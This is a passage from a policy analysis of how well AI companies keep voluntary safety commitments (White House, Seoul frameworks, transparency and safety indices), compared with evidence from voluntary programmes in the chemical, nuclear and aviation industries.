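The rubric was arguably too harsh here. The commitment let companies choose between starting a new bounty and extending an old one, but Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so Adobe got 50% for doing one of the two. The average for this commitment was 34%, but it would have been 50% if either option had earned full marks, because eight of the 16 companies had done at least one.

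A company can also take some action and still score zero. Adobe's staff red-team Firefly, but Adobe scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
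| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%.

The high score for watermarking is partly artificial, because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. Scale AI, which sells data and AI services, got four of its 11 points this way. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

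The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in the summary and gives it full marks in the detailed results. The commitment ranks last among the commitments with either average. Some of the silence may be prudent, since describing defences in detail could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think others could disclose more without much risk.

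### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The earlier group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The scores support this explanation, since the kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Six of the first seven signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and earned the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group.

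Forum membership itself earned some credit because members share information about risks with each other. But this could affect at most two of the 30 indicators, so it could explain at most about seven percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and the other ten companies.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

One promise in the Seoul commitments is much easier to check because it called for a public document by a set date. Signatories agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit, which made the deadline 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

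Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the frameworks, listed 11 soon after the deadline, including a draft from xAI. Ten came from the original signatories. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing.

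Some of the later signatories may have had little time to publish a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, gained more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined after the summit, missed the deadline but had published its framework by March, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks.

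The count then stopped rising, and in December 2025 METR still listed 12 frameworks, with six signatories having none. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral AI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so it may have a framework that it shows only to the AI Office, but that would not satisfy the Seoul promise to publish one.

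A company can publish a framework and still not keep its promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the commitments, concluded in February 2025 that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to meet some part of them. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had already published a framework, so the group was judging the contents of frameworks as well as whether they existed. Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI set itself a new deadline of 10 May for its final version and missed that too.

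Experts who graded the frameworks for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 gave Anthropic's a B- and xAI's a D. They found that companies rarely stated in numbers what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also questioned who could enforce the frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has not defined who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

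Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Seoul text lets them change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all since weakened or dropped promises to pause development, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A clause about developing science was probably not meant to cover this, but the commitments give no one the authority to decide.

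### Two indices that ask companies for information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average depends on which companies the researchers include and how strict their indicators are, so it is a rough guide to how any one company has changed.

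Companies can take part in this index by writing their own transparency reports and working with the researchers to update what they disclose. Those that did scored considerably higher, and the researchers concluded that scores depend largely on how much effort a company puts in.

Companies that focus on business customers took the top three places, and the researchers found IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon consistently more transparent than companies that sell to consumers or to both. This fits the prediction that business customers give their suppliers a reason to disclose.

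A company's record in one scheme reveals little about its record in another. IBM has never reported under HAIP and has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned five of the six highest scores in the White House study, but all five ranked in the middle of the transparency index. The index researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one.

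In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed nine developers a 35-question survey about matters they often keep private, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to outside testers. It added the answers to public evidence on 37 indicators and gave everything to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas.

| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Grade for current harms |
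|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | 0.33 | F |

Each of the five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not. Those that answered averaged 1.83, and the others averaged 0.58. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this split would be one in 126.

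### Why cooperative companies score higher

Part of the difference comes from how the institute constructs the index. Answering the survey is one of ten indicators for information sharing, and reporting under HAIP, signing the EU code and joining the Seoul commitments are three others. The experts chose their own weights, but if the ten indicators had equal weight, going from zero to an A on the survey indicator would raise a company's information-sharing grade by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07. That increase in the overall score is seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, so the clean split may exist only because Z.ai answered the survey.

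Answering the survey can also help a company in other areas, such as whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Other companies can still earn some credit by describing theirs in the survey, but if they don't answer, experts have nothing to grade.

These effects are too small to explain the whole gap. The grades for current harms depend less on the survey because they draw heavily on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. The two groups are less clearly separated on those grades, since Alibaba got the same grade as Z.ai and a better one than Meta. But when the letters are converted to points, the companies that answered average about 1.8 and the others about 0.6, almost the same gap as in the overall scores. The companies that answered seem to have actually performed better, at least on what the index covers.

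That still doesn't show that cooperating improved them. Companies that were already careful may be more willing to answer questions. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may have lowered its score, but the experts also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexualised images of minors. A company with such a record has less to gain from answering, so xAI's poor conduct may have led it not to answer.

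The White House scores allow a rough test of the same question for HAIP. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, and HAIP reporting opened in February 2025. Six of their 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) reported in the first round. Those six had averaged 72% in the White House study and the other ten just over 40%, so the large difference existed before HAIP reporting began.

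Some of the six helped design HAIP in 2024 and may have started to prepare then, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of about 30 points. The White House study measured what companies published, so the test shows that HAIP attracted companies that already disclosed more, but not whether those companies were safer.

To measure the effect of joining HAIP, researchers would have to score the same companies again on the same rubric and compare the changes inside and outside the programme. If the six reporters rose from 72% to 80% by the end of 2026 and similar companies outside HAIP rose from 60% to 68%, joining would seem to have made no difference, even though the reporters would still be ahead. Similar companies would be hard to find, because most of the companies outside HAIP are in a different business from Google or OpenAI. Researchers have had more success with older programmes in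 other industries, where they could follow many more companies for longer.

Even a real rise in scores might reflect better documents rather than better conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down because it had actively enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. In these cases journalists or former employees had revealed something about the companies' practice, and an analyst who had seen only the policies would have given higher grades.

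### Disagreements over the scores

Eight of the 16 White House signatories have published their own accounts of how they met their commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of those accounts. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about what its models can and cannot do. The researchers counted that as public reporting, which is a separate commitment. They gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared non-public information, which avoids crediting the same document twice. The disagreement probably had little effect on Meta's score, because Meta still received the point for sharing information with other companies.

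The signatories could also object that most of the commitments never required them to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues concede this for every commitment except the one on public reporting. They reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what the public can see, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. This is a reasonable standard for accountability, but the share of promises actually kept could be higher than the 53% average, if companies kept some without publishing anything, or lower, if some of the published claims are untrue.

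The researchers mostly agree with another likely complaint from companies, that the commitments are vague and fit some companies badly. For example, they question what would count as "protecting children". They gave Meta the point because it works with child-protection organisations, although they also say that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also doubt that companies that mostly don't develop models should have had to promise to protect model weights. They recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, with duties assigned according to each company's role.

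The AI Safety Index is open to different objections. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still have excellent safety practices. Another indicator is HAIP reporting, which Chinese developers are not eligible for. The institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so they can judge those companies in context, but the experts decide how much allowance to make.

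If someone ranked HAIP reports, companies might work to raise their scores rather than improve their practices. The transparency index gives some support to this worry, since a company can raise its result by putting effort into the index itself. But that effort also produced information that outsiders could use. Such gaming does most harm when a company can gain points without disclosing anything new, for example by signing another pledge.

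### Credibility without verification

The White House and Seoul commitments both lacked verification, but it is much easier to tell which companies broke the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Wang and colleagues had to make 480 judgements to assess the White House commitments, many of which readers can dispute, while METR needed only a list of documents to check the Seoul promise. An organiser that can't afford to verify practices can still make its scheme more credible by asking for things anyone can see, such as a named document by a fixed date.

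However, companies may then do only the part that outsiders can see. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's experts found most of those they examined weak on thresholds, audits and authority. The organiser could ask for more specific details, such as the name of the person who can stop a release or the test result that would require stopping it. A reader could check in a few minutes whether a framework contains those details, but not whether the company would act on them.

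Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done it anyway. HAIP already does part of this. Its questionnaire covers companies' practices, but not what they changed because of the Code. A question about this would help researchers distinguish the scheme's effects from what companies would have done anyway, although some companies would exaggerate its influence. Wang and colleagues also praised the page on which Anthropic matches its actions to its commitments. Most of the answers in Anthropic's first HAIP report link to that page.

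The lack of verification also matters more to some users of the scheme than to others. A customer choosing a supplier may not care why HAIP members disclose more. If careful companies join and less careful ones stay out, membership is a useful hint even if joining doesn't change how any company behaves. But a government deciding whether to promote the scheme needs to know whether joining changes what companies do, which none of these studies can show.

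## What studies of voluntary programmes in other industries found

Older voluntary programmes provide better evidence on whether joining changes what companies do. The American chemical industry's programme had 130 member companies in 1990, and since 1987 the US government has collected yearly figures on toxic emissions from factories inside and outside the programme. Researchers could therefore follow the same factories for a decade and compare their emissions as well as their owners' promises. AI safety reporting has no comparable record, because only 16 organisations have reported under HAIP twice and nobody measures the risk from each AI company every year.

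### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived near a plant, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

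Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required specific practices but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so.

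HAIP also relies on self-assessment, and the OECD has let participants miss deadlines without penalty. The chemical association had more reason to be lenient, because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. This should be less of an obstacle for the OECD, which is not an association of competitors.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they expected for its size and line of business. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised.

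Members were larger and better known than non-members and concentrated more on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar firms and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox suggest these companies had the most to gain, because membership offered help with improving and some protection from criticism.

Members did not catch up after they joined. From 1990, non-members' annual emissions reductions were about 11 percentage points greater than before, while members' were only about two points greater. In a separate test, members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but the gap could have been due to chance once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this second test had few changes in membership to draw on.

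King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had slowed its members' progress. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have had its greatest benefit among companies that had not joined, by drawing critics' attention to them. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

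### Separating the members from the programme

If dirtier companies chose to join, a simple comparison would make even a useful programme look harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, even though nobody pressed that plant to change. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner, the programme is probably the cause.

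A working version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before this correction, members emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members. After it, the gap was 3% to 5% and not distinguishable from zero, so most of the apparent harm was a selection effect. The researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, that membership had reduced pollution per employee by more than 2%.

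The version published in 2013 was less favourable to the programme. Using data on 3,278 plants, it estimated that members polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants outside the programme, and 15.1% more per employee. Such a large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. But neither version found that members became cleaner on average, and King and Lenox didn't either.

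The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching member plants with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the researchers valued even the smaller reduction at $180 million a year.

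Companies may have taken accident prevention more seriously because accidents do much of their harm to the company itself. An explosion can destroy the plant and injure its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms people outside. A programme that spreads good practice is useful to companies that already want to improve. An AI scheme might likewise help developers protect their model weights from theft, which would harm them badly, but do much less about risks that fall mainly on the public.

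### What changed when auditors arrived

The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe its main parts in an early draft of their research on certification. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from independent auditors, who visited their headquarters and some of their plants. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, but did not limit its emissions.

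In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at plants outside the programme, and found no detectable effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

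These results are disappointing for anyone who expects audits alone to fix a weak programme, but they have several possible explanations. The auditors examined management systems, and a company can have an orderly system for a plant that still pollutes heavily. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so the programme had less to add. And if membership had already prevented many accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found, the auditors had fewer left to prevent.

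An audit of HAIP reports could have the same problem. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a written policy on testing its models but not check whether the tests found anything or whether anyone acted on the results. Customers would still benefit from knowing that the policy exists, which they can't be sure of now. But a government that wanted safer models would need the auditor to examine the tests themselves.

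### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard whose members share a reputation, and it has required outside audits from the start. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. They suggest that a good management system deals with the root causes of violations and also benefits the company that runs it. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they conclude that members also pollute less on average.

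Researchers disagree more about pollution than about compliance. Toffel, like Potoski and Prakash, found that pollution fell more at certified facilities, according to a review by Vidovic and colleagues. King and others found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement in emissions. Several early surveys favoured the standard, but some relied on answers from people who had probably made the decision to adopt it, and one covered only adopters.

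ISO 14001 had better results than Responsible Care, where certifying members had no visible effect, even though the chemical association modelled its certification on the ISO standard. One explanation is that facilities chose ISO 14001 knowing it included audits, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined without them. Facilities that volunteer for an audit may already intend to improve, and researchers can't observe intentions. A management system may also improve legal compliance more easily than it reduces emissions, because a facility can stop missing permit deadlines by keeping a better calendar but may need new equipment to pollute less.

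An organiser of an AI scheme could learn something by making audits optional before requiring them. Customers could see which companies had accepted, which would be informative even if the audits changed nothing. To measure whether audits improve conduct, however, the organiser would have to introduce them for companies that had not asked for them, which is closer to what the chemical association did.

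### Early and late joiners

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) compared early and late members of the Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electricity companies volunteered to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Early joiners were more likely than late joiners to cooperate in substance rather than only symbolically. The two groups faced different pressures from the institutions around them.

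A company that joins late can share in a reputation that others have built. It may also join because its absence has become awkward, in which case just being listed as a member solves most of its problem. The early White House signatories also scored higher than the later ones, though probably because they were a different kind of company.

Late joiners aren't always worse than early ones. King and Lenox found that the companies that joined Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 largely resembled existing members, and saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join. Russo's research on ISO 14001, which Vidovic and colleagues also reviewed, gives the Climate Challenge result more support, because it linked early adoption to lower emissions. But it also found that a facility's emissions fell the longer it stayed certified, so a late joiner may look worse partly because it has had less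 time to improve.

Joining dates are harder to interpret for HAIP, because version 1 of the questionnaire was a poor fit for many of the organisations that joined later. A healthcare company that waited for a form it could sensibly answer isn't comparable to an electricity company that waited until everyone else had joined.

### Pressure from shareholders and regulators

Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied why companies disclose their climate strategies, risks and emissions. They tested two kinds of pressure, shareholder action and the threat of regulation. They found that pressure led the companies it targeted to disclose, and that pressure aimed elsewhere had a spillover effect, leading other companies to disclose too.

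This supports a Tokyo interviewee's suggestion that companies would have a strong reason to report under HAIP if investors valued it. The spillover effects also suggest that investors may not need to challenge every company. If shareholders asked Meta's board why the company hadn't reported, the boards of other companies that hadn't reported might prepare an answer. But Reid and Toffel studied whether companies disclosed, so their results don't show that shareholders can make a company safer.

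A promise of lighter regulation may also attract companies, if they believe it. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* compares case studies from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, where companies had agreed with regulators to cut pollution. Companies and regulators carried out these agreements where regulators could credibly commit to their goals. Making a credible commitment was harder in countries where power was fragmented and many groups could intervene in policymaking. A company has less reason to spend money under an agreement with one agency if another agency or the legislature may soon undo it. HAIP participants that hope for compatible national rules have a similar problem, because the OECD can't promise that any government will accept their reports.

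Regulators can also strengthen a voluntary programme by acting on what it finds. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its assessment with the federal nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The operators also had two advantages that AI developers lack: there were few of them, and regulation limited competition between them.

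### Confidential reporting in aviation

In aviation, individuals do much of the voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to report incidents they were involved in or saw. The American government created the ASRS after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that different parts of the aviation system were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, guidance from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

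The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of the system but does not run it. NASA receives the reports and removes identifying details, according to the FAA's rules for the programme. NASA cannot punish pilots. NASA (2017) says that this arrangement assures independence and confidentiality, and that the system is meant for learning, not for whistleblowing or enforcement.

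Reporters also get limited immunity. A regulation reproduced in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who filed a report may still avoid the penalty, subject to conditions. AOPA says that pilots often file for this reason. Pilots who only want to protect their licences still supply information about what went wrong, so the system doesn't depend on people being unusually public-spirited.

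Everyone in American aviation can use the system, so researchers have no natural comparison group for measuring how many accidents it has prevented. They can't work this out from the number of reports either, because a rise might mean that flying had become more dangerous or that more pilots had heard about the immunity.

The design would need changes to work for AI. The FAA's offer to waive penalties attracts pilots because the agency can otherwise penalise them, but most HAIP participants face no penalty that a regulator could waive. The offer would make more sense for frontier developers, which have legal duties in the European Union and California. However, an engineer at one of these companies who reports a near miss may fear their employer more than the regulator, so an individual reporting system for AI would also need to protect staff from dismissal.

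Confidentiality also makes reports less useful to customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier learns nothing about it from an anonymous report, and HAIP's value to customers depends on naming companies. Confidential reports of near misses would therefore have to supplement HAIP reports. They could cover the incidents that companies leave out of their HAIP reports.

### What the studies suggest together

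| Programme | Who checks members | What backs the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mainly the members themselves | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Pollution no better than outside, possibly worse; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | Certification is compulsory for members | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
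| ISO 14001 | Independent auditors | No certificate without an audit | Better legal compliance; researchers disagree about emissions |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute | A regulator that can close plants | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |
| HAIP | Nobody checks the substance | Delisting, which the OECD has not used for missed updates | Not yet measured |

Large and well-known companies join most consistently, both in the chemical industry and in HAIP. Membership also tends to persist. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, a typical plant had a 91% chance of being in Responsible Care if it had been a member the year before, and a 1.7% chance if it had not. Persuading a company to submit its first report may therefore gain an organiser more than one year of participation, as long as renewal is easy.

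The studies disagree about whether members start out better or worse than other companies. Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters, while the AI companies that joined HAIP first already had higher scores for keeping their White House commitments. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the White House scores measured disclosure and the chemical studies measured pollution. A large chemical company could have published more about the environment than its smaller competitors and still polluted more.

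Free riding seems most likely when outsiders can't tell diligent members from careless ones. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) separates two forms of free riding: poor performers may join to improve their image, and members may do less after joining. An entry test can keep out poor performers, but only continued checking can stop members from reducing their efforts. HAIP has no entry test and no continued checking.

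Outside audits are the most common remedy, but their record is mixed. The threat of expulsion is harder to judge because the chemical association never carried it out. King and Lenox plausibly blame Responsible Care's poor results on its lack of sanctions, but they had no version of the programme with sanctions for comparison. Their comparison with nuclear power is suggestive, though the two industries differed in many other ways.

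The threat of regulation also needs to be specific. Chemical companies created Responsible Care partly because they expected stricter laws. That expectation got them to join but did not make them cleaner than non-members. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, could inspect a particular plant and close it. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside groups or the threat of regulation, and have clear, impartial evaluation. For AI, a vague prospect of new laws might get more companies onto the OECD's list without changing much else.

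### How far the comparison goes

These studies depended on someone measuring harm. American factories above a certain size have to report their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals, but the figures were difficult to use. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might record its production ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. Experts also disagreed about which chemicals were most toxic. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with two other sets and found correlations of only 0.43 and 0.13, although their findings held when they used the least similar set.

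Measuring the danger from AI is much harder. Researchers can count some incidents, but companies decide whether to disclose many of them, and researchers can learn little from a count about severe harms that have not yet happened. A company that monitors its agents closely may also report more incidents than one that doesn't look. King and Lenox had the same concern about emissions, but members and non-members were at least subject to the same legal requirement.

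There are also too few frontier developers for most of these methods to work. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's figures imply that, without the programme, a plant had about a 4.3% chance of an accident each year. If three AI developers each had the same chance of a serious accident, one would happen about every eight years. If a scheme cut the risk by 69%, one would happen about every 25 years, so researchers could wait decades without knowing whether the scheme had worked. Having so few developers could still help a scheme succeed, because small groups cooperate more easily, as nuclear operators did.

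Finally, a chemical plant may run for decades with much the same equipment, which gives researchers time to compare its performance before and after a change. AI companies replace their models far more often. OpenAI's report of April 2025 described tests of GPT-4o and o1, and by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's incidents rose or fell between two annual reports, a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of reporting from the effect of new models. If AI companies were audited every three years, as in Responsible Care, an auditor might return to find none of the models from the previous visit in use.
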